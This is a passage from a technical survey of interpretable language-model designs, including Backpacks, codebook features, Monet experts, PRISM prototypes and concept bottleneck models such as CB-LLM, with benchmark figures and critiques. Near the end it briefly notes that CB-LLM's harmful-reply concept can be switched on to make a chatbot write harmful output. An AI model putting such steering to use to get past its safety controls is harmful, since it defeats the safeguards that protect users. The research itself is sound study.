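English tokens are often whole words, which suits a design that attaches meaning to tokens. Most Chinese words consist of several characters, so *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (Sun and Hewitt, 2023) tested the design with one character per token. The 134-million-parameter Backpack had a perplexity of 9.18, slightly worse than the 8.87 of a 104-million-parameter transformer. The Backpack was also harder to train, because a batch of poor text could change the sense vectors drastically.

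The model seems to combine characters into words in fairly fixed proportions. Each character's share of a word's weight stayed within 20 percent of its average in more than 90 percent of cases. People can adjust these proportions to change the model's predictions. For example, the word for "beach" combines characters meaning "sand" and "beach". Emphasising the first made the character for "castle" 1.42 times as likely to follow, and emphasising the second made "bask" 1.48 times as likely.

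The gender edits were less consistent than in English. Deleting sense 15 from one character of the word for "soldier" lowered the bias ratio from 58 to 21. But deleting it from both characters of a word worked less well than deleting it from one, and reducing sense 3 helped with "police" but not with other words. Sun and Hewitt suspect that their model was too small and trained too briefly to encode gender in a single sense.

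### Editing from a single example

Choosing senses by hand doesn't scale to thousands of corrections. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automated the choice. A developer supplies one simple statement, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", and the edited model is tested on whether it can use the fact in more complicated passages. A program finds the senses that get much more weight on the statement than on ordinary text. It fine-tunes about ten of the model's roughly 800,000 senses for each statement and freezes the network that computes the weights. For a statement about Nauru, the program changed senses of "aur", a fragment of the country's name.

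The fine-tuning moves each chosen sense towards the output vector of the right word. Because the senses add directly to the logits, that word's score rises wherever the sense gets weight.

The researchers limited how much an edit could raise the model's loss on general text, and measured how many percentage points the success rate gained, averaged over six kinds of correction:

| Allowed rise in loss | Editing senses | Fine-tuning all weights | LoRA |
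|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.6 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.01% | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.001% | 4.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Editing senses is most useful when almost no side effects are acceptable. Even then, most of the gain came from balancing pronouns (12.0 points) and verb agreement (10.6), while capitals improved by only 2.6 points. Under looser limits on side effects, the edits also spread somewhat to cases where they should not apply.

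Hewitt and colleagues also transferred the edits to GPT-J, which has no senses. They added the difference between the edited and unedited Backpacks' log-probabilities to GPT-J's own. This makes GPT-J easier to correct, but not easier to understand. Under the strictest limit, the method gained 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for LoRA on GPT-J itself. Under the looser limits, fine-tuning GPT-J directly worked better.

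### An opaque network chooses the weights

Hewitt and colleagues asked in 2023 whether Backpacks are inherently interpretable and answered, "No, but we believe no architecture is." For any prediction, we can list exactly how much each sense of each word raised or lowered each logit, but we can't tell from the list why the senses got those weights.

In the Dallas question, for example, the model might answer "Austin" because a sense of "Dallas" that promotes Texan cities got a large weight. The list would show that weight, but any intermediate step through Texas would happen inside the transformer that computes the weights, and this transformer has nearly three-quarters of the model's parameters. To find that step, an analyst would need the same post-hoc tools as for any other transformer.

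Summing senses may also limit what the model can express. Gao and colleagues point out that fixed senses may not be enough when meanings interact nonlinearly. In "not good", for example, the sense vectors of "good" point in the same directions as they would without "not". Hewitt and colleagues reply that the transformer can recognise the negation and shift weight to other senses, as long as the text contains suitable ones. They add that with enough independent senses, a sufficiently complex network could use them as an arbitrary set of building blocks. Their model's vectors have 768 numbers, so 48 different tokens with 16 senses each could supply 768 independent directions, although the model can combine them only with non-negative weights.

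This reply supports the claim that the model is expressive but weakens the claim that it is interpretable. If the transformer produces a suitable vector by combining hundreds of senses, many of which partly cancel out, the top words of any one sense do little to explain why the model used it. People also name the senses only after training, so a concept they care about may not have a sense of its own. CB-LLM avoids that problem by fixing its concepts in advance.

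An experiment with later Backpacks suggests that their predictions depend heavily on the mixture of senses. Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026), in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, adapted English Backpacks to four other languages and then kept only the most heavily weighted sense of each token. The next-token loss rose from about 3 to nearly 9, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing over the vocabulary. The test may exaggerate the effect, since it changes every token at once and produces sums that did not occur in training. But a short explanation that names one sense per word would clearly leave out much of what the model uses.

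### Larger Backpacks and attempts at conversion

It is still uncertain, as it was in 2023, whether Backpacks remain competitive at larger sizes. The largest published ones appear to be those of Cruz and colleagues, who used transformers of up to 762 million parameters to compute the weights. After adaptation to Indonesian, the smallest model had a perplexity of 10.58 and the largest 8.18, so the design benefits from scale. However, they did not compare the larger Backpacks with transformers of the same size, and they left billion-parameter models to future work. Steerling-8B, by Madsen and colleagues, uses exact sums at 8 billion parameters, but it adds up contributions from concepts instead of word senses.

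Converting an existing model would take much less compute than training a large Backpack from scratch. Cruz and Aji (2026) tried this in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* with SmolLM2-360M, an ordinary model with 360 million parameters. Its perplexity rose from 25 to between 196 and 357, depending on the training method. Freezing the original weights and training only the new parts did not prevent the increase.

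Cruz and Aji attribute the failure to the sum of senses covering too few directions. Each token has 32 senses, but the 32 most important directions in the model's final hidden states capture only 85 percent of the variance, and capturing 99 percent takes 697 directions. This can't be the whole explanation, because a Backpack adds up the senses of every token so far, and 22 tokens with 32 senses each supply 704 vectors. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that the senses vary with the input and that their argument doesn't prove conversion impossible.

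Their alternative, ACROS, leaves the original model frozen and adds a weighted sum of senses to its final hidden state:

new hidden state = original hidden state + g × sum of senses,

where training adjusts the single number g, starting from zero. Perplexity stayed at 25.1. The senses could identify which dictionary meaning a word had in context with a score of 65 out of 100, but the original hidden states scored 64 by the same procedure.

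ACROS preserves the model's predictions largely because the senses hardly affect them. The senses reportedly contribute 1.7 percent, presumably relative to the size of the original hidden state. Strengthening the best sense by a fifth raised the probability of suitable synonyms by only 0.16 percent on average, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the sense. The effect was about half as large with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Nearly all of each prediction is in the leftover term, so ACROS is training-time augmentation rather than interpretability by construction.

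## Codebooks, small experts and prototypes: predictions built from countable parts

A Backpack's transformer can give any sense any weight, so a prediction may depend on hundreds of small contributions. Other designs limit the model to a fixed stock of parts and let only some of them act on each token. Training determines what the parts do, and researchers interpret them afterwards. They hope that a part that is either in use or not will be easier to understand than a number that can take any value.

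### Codes that are either on or off

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, started from trained transformers and inserted codebooks after the attention heads, the feed-forward blocks, or both. A codebook is a learned list of vectors, called codes. For an output vector a, it computes the cosine similarity with every code c_i,

sim(a, c_i) = (a · c_i) / (‖a‖ ‖c_i‖),

picks the k most similar codes, and passes on their plain sum in place of a.

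Suppose a = (3, 1) and the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2). The similarities are 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89, so with k = 2 the model continues with (1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2). The result would be the same for a = (6, 2), because cosine similarity ignores length. Unlike an SAE, a codebook has no adjustable activity for each direction and no leftover term, so information can't pass through in weak activations the way it seemed to in SoLU models. With 10,000 codes and k = 1, a codebook can pass on about 13 bits, while a vector of 128 numbers carries 512 bits even at four bits per number.

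The whole model then needs fine-tuning to work with the codes. Tamkin and colleagues used the ordinary next-token loss plus a term that keeps the chosen codes close to the vectors they replace. Training the codes alone, with the model frozen, worked much worse.

### A process with a hundred known states

To check whether codes correspond to anything real, the team generated data with a known hidden structure, using a random process with 100 numbered states that each lead to ten others with equal probability. A path through states 18, 00 and 39 becomes the digits 1 8 0 0 3 9, and a four-layer transformer has to predict the next digit.

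They studied a model with codebooks everywhere and k = 1, so each token uses 20 codes, one for each of the four heads and the feed-forward block in every layer. In the later feed-forward blocks, they found codes for particular states and for particular digits following a state. There are 686 combinations of state and digit, far more than the 128 neurons they counted in each block. When a state's code was active, the process was in that state 97.1 percent of the time on average. The figure for the best single neuron was 70.5 percent, with its threshold set to catch as many cases as the code did.

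The codes also affect the output. When the researchers replaced the active codes in the feed-forward blocks with those for a different state and digit, the model's predictions became almost identical to its usual predictions for that case. Changing only one block had a much smaller effect, so this information is spread across several blocks.

However, the clean match between codes and states comes from the model whose performance the codebooks reduced most. Only 64 percent of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97 percent for the ordinary model. Using 16 codes at a time raised the valid share to 92 percent, and using 128 raised it to 96 percent.

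### Codebooks in language models

The largest codebook models had 410 million parameters and 24 layers, and the team fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Next-token loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 410 million parameters | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| Ordinary, 160 million parameters | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| 410 million, codebooks on attention heads, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410 million, codebooks on attention heads, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
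| 410 million, codebooks on feed-forward blocks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |

The version that Tamkin and colleagues interpreted uses eight codes per attention head. It predicts about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. Its feed-forward blocks have no codebooks, so a large part of its computation is as hard to interpret as an ordinary model's.

Some codes responded to months, football, or names starting with B. But in a small model trained on children's stories, a code for fighting could be active on the word "the" and not on "quarrel" next to it. The researchers suspect that the model stores information on nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention.

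Activating 18 football codes across eight heads of the Wikipedia model, each code replacing one that the model had chosen, raised the share of texts that mentioned football from 7.5 to 47.5 percent. Replacing all eight active codes in each of these heads with copies of a single football code raised the share to 95 percent. The test only detected words about the topic, so it doesn't measure how good the texts were. Gao and colleagues consider it an open question how codebooks behave in larger models.

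### How Monet makes 262,144 experts from 1,024 halves

Many large models already use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces a feed-forward block with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Developers use it to save computation. With only dozens of experts in a layer, each has to handle many unrelated topics. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) argues that each expert could have a single meaning if there were enough of them, and gives each layer 262,144.

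Storing so many separate experts would take far too much memory. In the version with 1.4 billion parameters, a hidden state has 2,048 numbers and each expert has 16 neurons. The lower half of an expert, which reads the hidden state, has 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 weights, and so does the upper half, which writes the result. At this size, 262,144 complete experts would need about 17 billion weights per layer. Monet stores 512 lower halves and 512 upper halves, about 34 million weights, and treats every pair as an expert. Expert (i, j) computes

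E_ij(x) = V_j φ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j,

where U_i is a lower half, V_j an upper half, φ the nonlinear function, and b_i and c_j are constants. The router scores the lower and upper halves separately, and an expert's weight is the product of its two scores.

The experts are therefore not independent. Suppose the router gives two lower halves weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and two upper halves 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying these weights gives the four pairs 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. The router can't activate only pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2), because they use all four halves, which also activates (1, 2) and (2, 1). The model's eight routing heads choose separately, which loosens the restriction, but some experts will still be active because other active experts use their halves, rather than because of their meaning.

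Park and colleagues also tried cutting the experts into left and right halves, which worked better. They trained these models and ordinary Llama-style ones on 100 billion tokens each. Monet's three sizes, the largest with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 45.3, 47.8 and 51.1 percent over eight benchmarks. The slightly smaller ordinary models averaged 46.3, 48.4 and 52.0 percent. The middle-sized Monet needed about 8 percent more computation than its counterpart.

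The paper contrasts this small loss with that of Gemma 2 2B, whose average fell from 57.1 to 47.3 percent when SAE reconstructions replaced its feed-forward outputs. This comparison is a little unfair, because an analyst can use an SAE without running the model on its reconstructions.

### Switching off a subject or a programming language

If each expert holds one kind of knowledge, removing the experts for one subject should remove the model's knowledge of that subject and leave its other knowledge intact. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to one of 14 school and university subjects if the router used it at least twice as much for that subject as for any other. About a third of the experts met this threshold. The researchers then switched off each subject's experts in turn and gave the model a multiple-choice test.

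Removing the biology experts lowered the biology score by 4.7 points, and removing the chemistry experts lowered the chemistry score by 5.5. Most other scores changed by about a point or less, though biology also lost 2.4 points without the chemistry experts. Physics fell by only 1.2 points and law by 0.8 when their own experts were removed. These effects are small, but the scores had little room to fall, because the model answered only about 35 percent of questions correctly overall and guessing gets 25 percent. The engineering test had only 145 questions, so its drop of 4.1 points is a difference of six answers.

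The results for programming languages are much stronger. They come from a Monet model trained on code. The score is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 100 attempts. Removing the Python experts lowered the Python score by 30.6 points and the scores in five other languages by an average of 1.1 points. When asked to complete a Python function, the model without its Python experts wrote a shell script in one case and something like C in another. Removing the JavaScript experts lowered the Python score by only 0.2 points, even though there were more than three times as many of them, so the number of experts removed doesn't explain the damage by itself.

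A subject is still spread over many experts, with 39,551 for biology and 118,407 for history, counted across six groups of layers that share their routing. These tests also do not show what any single expert represents. Park and colleagues give the example of two experts that respond to "Bay", one in place names and one in "Bayesian". But seven of the ten strongest examples for the first are the word "Water", mostly in the names of water agencies. They also had the model describe its own experts, and it described the one for cartilage as, among other things, a thin protective membrane. They acknowledge that they have not tested such descriptions quantitatively.

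Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) had a similar motivation for MoE-X, the model they introduced in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. They had observed that wide networks with few active neurons are more likely to capture interpretable properties. The post *a research bet on sae like expert architectures*, a status report on a project that builds on Monet, leaves open whether small experts with one meaning each can be built into a model. If they can't, according to the post, it would be worth learning why such units are harder to build in than to extract after training.

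### Do experts in ordinary models have subjects?

Park and colleagues applied the same test to OLMoE, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, and found no experts that specialised in any of the 14 subjects. Later studies of other models mostly agree that experts don't specialise by subject, though many are activated more often by some kinds of input than by others.

*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that a model uses whatever the subject. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) summarises similar findings that a small group of experts receives most of the routing weight, while some of the others are sensitive to subject. It explains routing by the geometry of the hidden states. Tokens with similar hidden states go to the same experts, whether or not that similarity matches a subject a person would name. What hidden states encode changes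 from layer to layer, so the experts' apparent specialities change too.

Experts divide more easily by language than by subject, but the extent varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares how much weight the router gives each expert on Hebrew and on English text. By the paper's threshold, 56.2 percent of the experts in a Qwen model were specialized for one of the two languages, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

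The most favourable evidence concerns the neurons inside experts. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), probes limited to one neuron often detected a concept almost as well as probes using many. Single-neuron probes did much worse in ordinary dense models. This suggests that routing reduces superposition, though the evidence comes only from probes.

Two studies from late 2026 help reconcile these results. *RouterInterp* (2026) proposes that each expert serves several unrelated "micro-domains", each a narrow slice of some subject. An expert might handle chemical formulas, football scores and French verbs, which would make it both specialised and polysemantic. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that experts contain neurons for several subjects, but that the router tends to send each expert text from the subjects for which it has a disproportionate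 number of neurons. Knowing which expert is active therefore gives us some information about the text, but usually not enough to identify its subject.

### Prototypes at the output

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, tried to tie each part to training examples, so that a person can look up where its meaning comes from. Their model, PRISM, is an ordinary transformer up to its final hidden state z. It compares z with a bank of learned vectors p_i, called prototypes, and gives each an activity a_i equal to its cosine similarity with z. It keeps the k largest activities and sets the others, and any negative ones, to zero. Then

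z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a_K p_K + r

logits = Wz = a₁(Wp₁) + a₂(Wp₂) + … + a_K(Wp_K) + Wr,

where W is the output matrix and r is the leftover term. Each prototype always promotes the same tokens, as a Backpack sense does, and only its strength varies.

In one example, the model continues "it can be fixed with a little". A prototype for set phrases raises the score of "bit", another for practical actions raises "help", and a third raises "love" and "care". Thirteen other prototypes and the leftover term make up the rest of each score.

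These equations would hold even for random prototypes, because r makes up any difference, as the leftover terms do in attribution graphs. So the prototypes explain a prediction only to the extent that training has made r unimportant. Because the prediction doesn't have to pass through the prototypes, PRISM is strictly speaking a form of training-time augmentation, although Ley and colleagues present it as interpretable by design.

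Training adds three terms to the next-token loss. One penalises the size of the leftover, r. The other two, the clustering terms, pull each prototype towards the most similar hidden state in the batch, and each hidden state towards its most similar prototype. The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on children's stories, using 1,024 prototypes with 16 active at a time. Removing the leftover raised the loss from 1.25 to 1.89, and removing the prototypes raised it by 8.1. The predictions therefore depend much more on the prototypes, but an explanation that omits the leftover still misses something that affects the predictions. With 64 active prototypes, removing the leftover raised the loss by only 0.2, but a reader has four times as many prototypes to consider.

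The prototypes also contribute more to predictions when the model is trained with them from scratch. They supplied 94 percent of the support for the correct token in such a model, but at most 72 percent in a finished model that was fine-tuned after they were added.

### What PRISM costs at 1.6 billion parameters

The largest PRISM model has 1.6 billion parameters and 16,384 prototypes, of which 32 are active at a time. The prototypes add 1.7 percent to the parameter count, and training runs at 97 percent of the usual speed. After training on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, the model averaged 48.95 percent on seven benchmarks, against 48.89 for an ordinary model, but its perplexity was about 5 percent higher. Smaller PRISM models had perplexities 10 to 14 percent higher than their ordinary counterparts, even with 256 active prototypes.

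On a second collection, which includes code and scientific text, PRISM scored 47.3 percent and the ordinary model scored 49.7. PRISM caught up only after training on 50 billion tokens, five times as many. So the design takes little compute to run, but it seems to learn considerably more slowly on some data.

The model's prototypes are easy to suppress. Ley and colleagues used keywords to find 86 prototypes that promote sexual words, then reversed their contributions while the model generated text. Over 50,000 pairs of texts, an automatic judge's score for sexual content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 out of 2, while its score for quality stayed at about 1. This control is useful, but it is a weak test of what the prototypes mean, because suppressing a prototype that promotes certain words is bound to make those words less likely.

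### How good is the link to the training data?

After clustering, the prototypes lie very close to real hidden states, so it is easy to find training passages that strongly activate each one. For example, a prototype that promotes "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership" is active on passages that end in "a sense of". These passages show what the prototype responds to, but it is harder to establish whether those passages caused the model to make a particular prediction.

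The usual estimate is an influence score, which approximates how the loss on a prediction would change if training had given one example slightly more weight:

influence = g_query · H⁻¹ g_train.

Each g lists how fast a loss changes with each parameter, and H describes how the parameters interact. (The sign depends on convention.) For a whole language model, H is far too large to compute, and errors in approximating it can greatly distort the score. PRISM restricts the calculation to the prototypes. A training token then affects the score only through the few prototypes it activates, so a program can store a short record for each token and reuse it for every query. Clustering also makes H easier to approximate, because the prototypes share fewer of the tokens that activate them.

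On the children's stories model, this was 470 times faster than EK-FAC, an established approximation that uses the full model. Nearly all of the gain comes from the stored records, since the same calculation without them was only twice as fast as EK-FAC. The fast version kept about 80 percent of the training texts that the slower prototype calculation ranked in its top 5 percent. Its rankings also overlapped substantially with those of EK-FAC. However, that comparison used only five query contexts, and EK-FAC is itself an estimate.

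The direct test would be to remove the supposedly influential texts, retrain the model, and see whether the prediction changes. Ley and colleagues leave further studies of this kind to future work. They note that retraining could also change how the transformer activates prototypes, which the prototype score doesn't measure. For now, PRISM can quickly find training text that resembles the basis of a prediction, but it is less certain that this text caused the prediction.

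### Does a discrete part have a clear meaning?

| | Codebook features | Monet | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part | A fixed vector, on or off | A pair of half-networks with a variable weight | A fixed vector with a variable strength |
| What it seems to mean | A state, word type or topic | A narrow topic or kind of word | A typical context and its likely next words |
| Active per token | 8 per attention head in each layer | 11 to 102 in a sample | 32 in the largest model |
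| Fixed effect on the logits | No | No | Yes |
| Largest model (parameters) | 410 million | 4.1 billion | 1.6 billion |

The figures for Monet come from a sample that Park and colleagues published with their code, in which "of" activated 11 experts and "County" activated 102. PRISM has the shortest list because its parts appear only at the output. That list, like a Backpack's list of senses, doesn't show how the transformer arrived at those parts. Codes and experts are part of the intermediate steps inside the layers, but a codebook model with 24 layers uses well over a thousand codes per token.

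A part can be discrete and still have no meaning of its own. Suppose a codebook has four codes, A to D, and two are active at a time. There are six possible pairs, so the model can represent six topics, such as French with A and B, dogs with A and C, and law with A and D. Each code is then active for three unrelated topics, and only the pairs have meaning. This can't happen within a codebook when only one code is active at a time (k = 1), but a code will still cover several things if there are fewer codes than things to represent. The experiment with 100 states avoided both problems because it used one code at a time and had 10,000 codes for at most 686 combinations. A language model surely needs to represent far more than that, and nobody can list it all.

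Discrete codes make some questions easier to answer. For example, we can find every passage in which a code was active without deciding how weak an activation can be before it stops counting. But PRISM's experiments suggest that training must also encourage clear meanings. A version without the clustering terms was just as sparse, but in a story about a birthday cake, the prototype that contributed most to predicting "cake" promoted "tiger", "gorilla" and "dancer". With clustering, the top prototype promoted "cake", "pastry" and "batter", and the model's overall loss rose by less than 1 percent.

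## CB-LLM: routing text generation through named concepts

To build a concept bottleneck model, developers first choose a list of named concepts. They then train one part of the model to recognise those concepts and make the final prediction depend on them alone. With codes, experts and prototypes, people can assign names only after training.

The idea is older than modern neural networks, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They write a prediction as

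ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ),

where g is a neural network that gives each concept a score, and f turns the scores into an answer. In one task, x was an X-ray of a knee, the concepts were ten findings that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs, and the answer was a grade for the severity of arthritis. In another, the model had to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

### Correcting a concept by hand

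Suppose a much simpler model grades knees from 0 to 3 with the formula

grade = 0.4 + 1.5 × bone spurs + 1.0 × narrowed joint.

It scores one X-ray 0.9 for bone spurs and 0.2 for a narrowed joint, so the grade is 0.4 + 1.35 + 0.2 = 1.95, or about 2. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets the spur score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.6, or about 1. The radiologist can make this correction without knowing anything about neural networks.

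Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. On the X-rays, replacing two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Without corrections, the bottleneck model was as accurate as an ordinary network on knees, but it misidentified 20 percent of the birds, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary network. The bird experiments assume that the person making corrections never misjudges a concept, so real corrections would help less.

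Corrections work only if each score measures the concept it is named after. For the most accurate bird model, the researchers trained g and f together to minimize the answer error plus a weighted concept error. When they gave the concept error too little weight in a knee model, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate, because f had learned to use something in the scores other than the findings they were named after.

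### Why text needs a side channel

Knee X-rays suit this design because radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade. Nobody has a comparable list of concepts for predicting the next word of a text. Suppose the only concepts are four news topics, and the text so far is "The Detroit Lions beat the Chicago". The sports concept can raise the score of "Bears", but it will also raise the score of "Cubs", and it can't show that a name should come next. If exactly one topic is on at a time, the model can make only four different predictions, whatever the text is. A longer list would help, but it would have to cover grammar, names, facts and anything relevant from earlier in the text.

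Designers usually deal with this by adding a side channel, a second set of unnamed numbers that can encode whatever the concepts leave out. Concept bottleneck generative models, which Madsen and colleagues took as a starting point, work this way. They are trained with three losses, one for generation, one for recognising the concepts, and one that pushes the named and unnamed parts to point at right angles to each other. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses the same three losses for protein sequences, with the third meant to prevent the unnamed part from repeating the known concepts.

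Keeping the named and unnamed parts at right angles doesn't ensure this. If a concept is either 1 or −1, the named part could be (1, 0) or (−1, 0) respectively, and the unnamed part (0, 1) or (0, −1). The two parts are always at right angles, but the concept's value can be read from either one.

### Leakage and bypassing

A model with a side channel can go wrong if its concept scores carry information that their names don't describe, which is called leakage, or if it bypasses the concepts and relies on the side channel.

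*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The researchers used two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on a dataset that contained no fours or fives. Both concepts were always false, so they should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. But a network given only the two predicted probabilities was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A probability of 0.02 instead of 0.001 for "is a four" suggests that a digit looks slightly like a four, which is information about its shape. The researchers had trained the concept scores before introducing the odd-or-even task, so the scores had not been optimized for it.

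A side channel may not solve this, even though it gives the extra information somewhere else to go. In another of their experiments, the answer depended on three concepts, but the model had names for only two of them. It also had one spare, unnamed number, which didn't reliably pick up the missing concept and sometimes contained information about the other two.

Leakage makes high accuracy weak evidence that a bottleneck's concepts mean anything. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), image models with random words as concepts still score much better than chance. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced the concepts with random combinations of an image model's activations. With enough of these combinations, the model was as accurate as one without a bottleneck.

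Debot and Marra (2025) measure bypassing in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* by replacing the side channel with a value that doesn't depend on the input and counting how often the answer stays the same. Image models trained only for accuracy scored low on this test. Some relied on the side channel even in a task where the named concepts were sufficient. Penalising changes in the answer during training greatly reduced this reliance but somewhat lowered accuracy when the concepts were incomplete. Debot and Marra left language to future work.

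*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of eliminating it, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. With only 22 bird attributes, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6 percent of birds, while a model with 500 additional unnamed numbers identified 73.3 percent. People could still correct the second model's concepts effectively, because its training also penalised wrong answers made when all the concepts were set to their true values. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species were also among the strict model's five largest, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

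Debot and Marra would not accept this as proof that the model is interpretable, since a model can respond well to corrections and still get much of its answer from the side channel. This one surely does, because the unnamed numbers add about 26 points of accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that the strict model explains no more and is much less accurate. This is a good argument for corrections, but the reason the model chose one species over another may still be in the 500 numbers.

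### CB-LLM as a classifier

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to language models, first for classification and then for text generation. The CB-LLM classifier is built from a pretrained model such as RoBERTa and has a strict bottleneck, with no side channel.

For each class, the researchers ask ChatGPT to list typical features, which become the concepts, such as "Overpriced" for negative reviews on the business-review site Yelp. A separate model turns every text and every concept into a vector, and the dot product of the two vectors measures how well the concept fits the text. Scoring a dataset of 560,000 texts this way took less than two hours, whereas asking a language model about every pair would have taken more than 100 million queries. The researchers then train a layer with one neuron per concept to reproduce these scores,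 set negative activations to zero, and fit a linear layer that predicts the class from the remaining activations. Each concept's contribution is its activation times its weight, as in the knee example.

Before training the concept layer, the program also "corrects" the scores by setting a concept to zero whenever ChatGPT listed it for a class other than the text's own. Suppose a negative review praises the lobster but complains about the price, and scores 0.5 for "Overpriced" and 0.4 for "Amazing flavors". The correction keeps the first score and sets the second to zero, although the review praises the flavour. The neuron for "Amazing flavors" therefore learns to respond partly to whether the review is positive, so the correction in effect builds leakage into the labels.

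| Dataset | Concepts | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | Ordinary RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 208 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 248 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News topics | 216 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 476 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

With the correction, CB-LLM matches an ordinary model, but some of its explanations mention things that aren't in the text. The explanation for a complaint about a haircut that had gone up to $32 included "Excessive fees", which is right, but also "Excessive ads" and "No valet service". The explanation for a favourable restaurant review included "Engaging podcasts". These concepts seem to work as general signs of a bad or good review.

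People preferred CB-LLM's explanations to those of an earlier concept bottleneck method, in which a language model labels the concepts. When they rated how well each neuron's name fitted the texts that activated it most, CB-LLM averaged 4.12 out of 5 and the earlier method 2.75, though the two tied at 3.47 on film reviews. In direct comparisons, raters chose CB-LLM's explanations half of the time. The study covered only the five most active neurons and five random texts per dataset, with three ratings of each. Sun and colleagues call this a test of faithfulness, but the raters could judge only whether an explanation sounded right.

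Switching off a concept is a better test of whether it matches its name. When the researchers removed "Overpriced" from the Yelp model, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model judged that 79 percent of these reviews complained about the price. The concept therefore mostly matches its name, though some of the remaining 21 percent probably reflect leakage.

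### CB-LLM as a text generator

The generator starts from Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its final hidden state feeds both a concept layer, which produces activations c, and an unnamed layer, which produces u. A linear layer then computes the logits:

logits = W_c c + W_u u + b.

The concepts are simply the dataset's own classes. For news, there are four: world, sports, business and technology.

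Besides the next-token loss, a concept loss trains c to identify the class of the text, and a penalty keeps most of the weights in W_c near zero. This would leave the model free to store the topic in u as well and ignore c. To discourage this, Sun and colleagues add an adversary, a linear classifier that tries to identify the topic from u. The classifier learns to guess correctly, while the unnamed layer learns to make its guesses uniform by minimising

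p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_n log p_n,

where the p's are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the n topics. If it is 97 percent sure of one topic and gives the other three 1 percent each, the sum is −0.17. If it gives all four 25 percent, the sum reaches its minimum of −1.39. The developers discard the adversary after training.

The researchers steered the model by setting one concept's activation to 100 and the others to 0. The model then generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and a separate classifier checked the topic. The researchers also measured the text's perplexity with the original Llama-3-8B, where a lower value suggests more fluent writing.

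| Dataset (number of concepts) | Steering by chance | Steering without adversary | Steering with adversary | Perplexity of CB-LLM's text | Perplexity of ordinary Llama's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews (2) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News (4) | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia (14) | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 37.6 | 41.5 |

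The adversary made a large difference to steering, especially with 14 concepts. The concept layer came within 1 percentage point of a model fine-tuned only to recognise topics. Training took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

The results for fluency are less clear. Sun and colleagues consider the differences in perplexity unimportant, because perplexity can reach about 500 for text that isn't fluent. But perplexity doubled on Yelp reviews, and on film reviews the version without the adversary scored 59.2, so the adversary seems to have made that model's writing worse. The test also measures only the text a model generates, not how well it predicts text written by people.

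The paper marks the ordinary model as impossible to steer, although users can steer a language model with a prompt, such as a request for sports news. CB-LLM needs a comparison with prompting, which did best in AxBench. An activation of 100 may also be far higher than the concept ever reaches by itself. If so, the test would show that the concept can control the topic, but not how much it contributes to normal predictions.

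In a more practical test, the team trained a chatbot with four concepts: harmless requests, harmful requests, harmless replies and harmful replies. It recognised harmful requests with 99.96 percent accuracy, and the steering score for its replies was 0.91. A user can see that the chatbot has classified a request as harmful and can override its reply, but can also use the same control to make it write a harmful one.

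### What a linear adversary can miss

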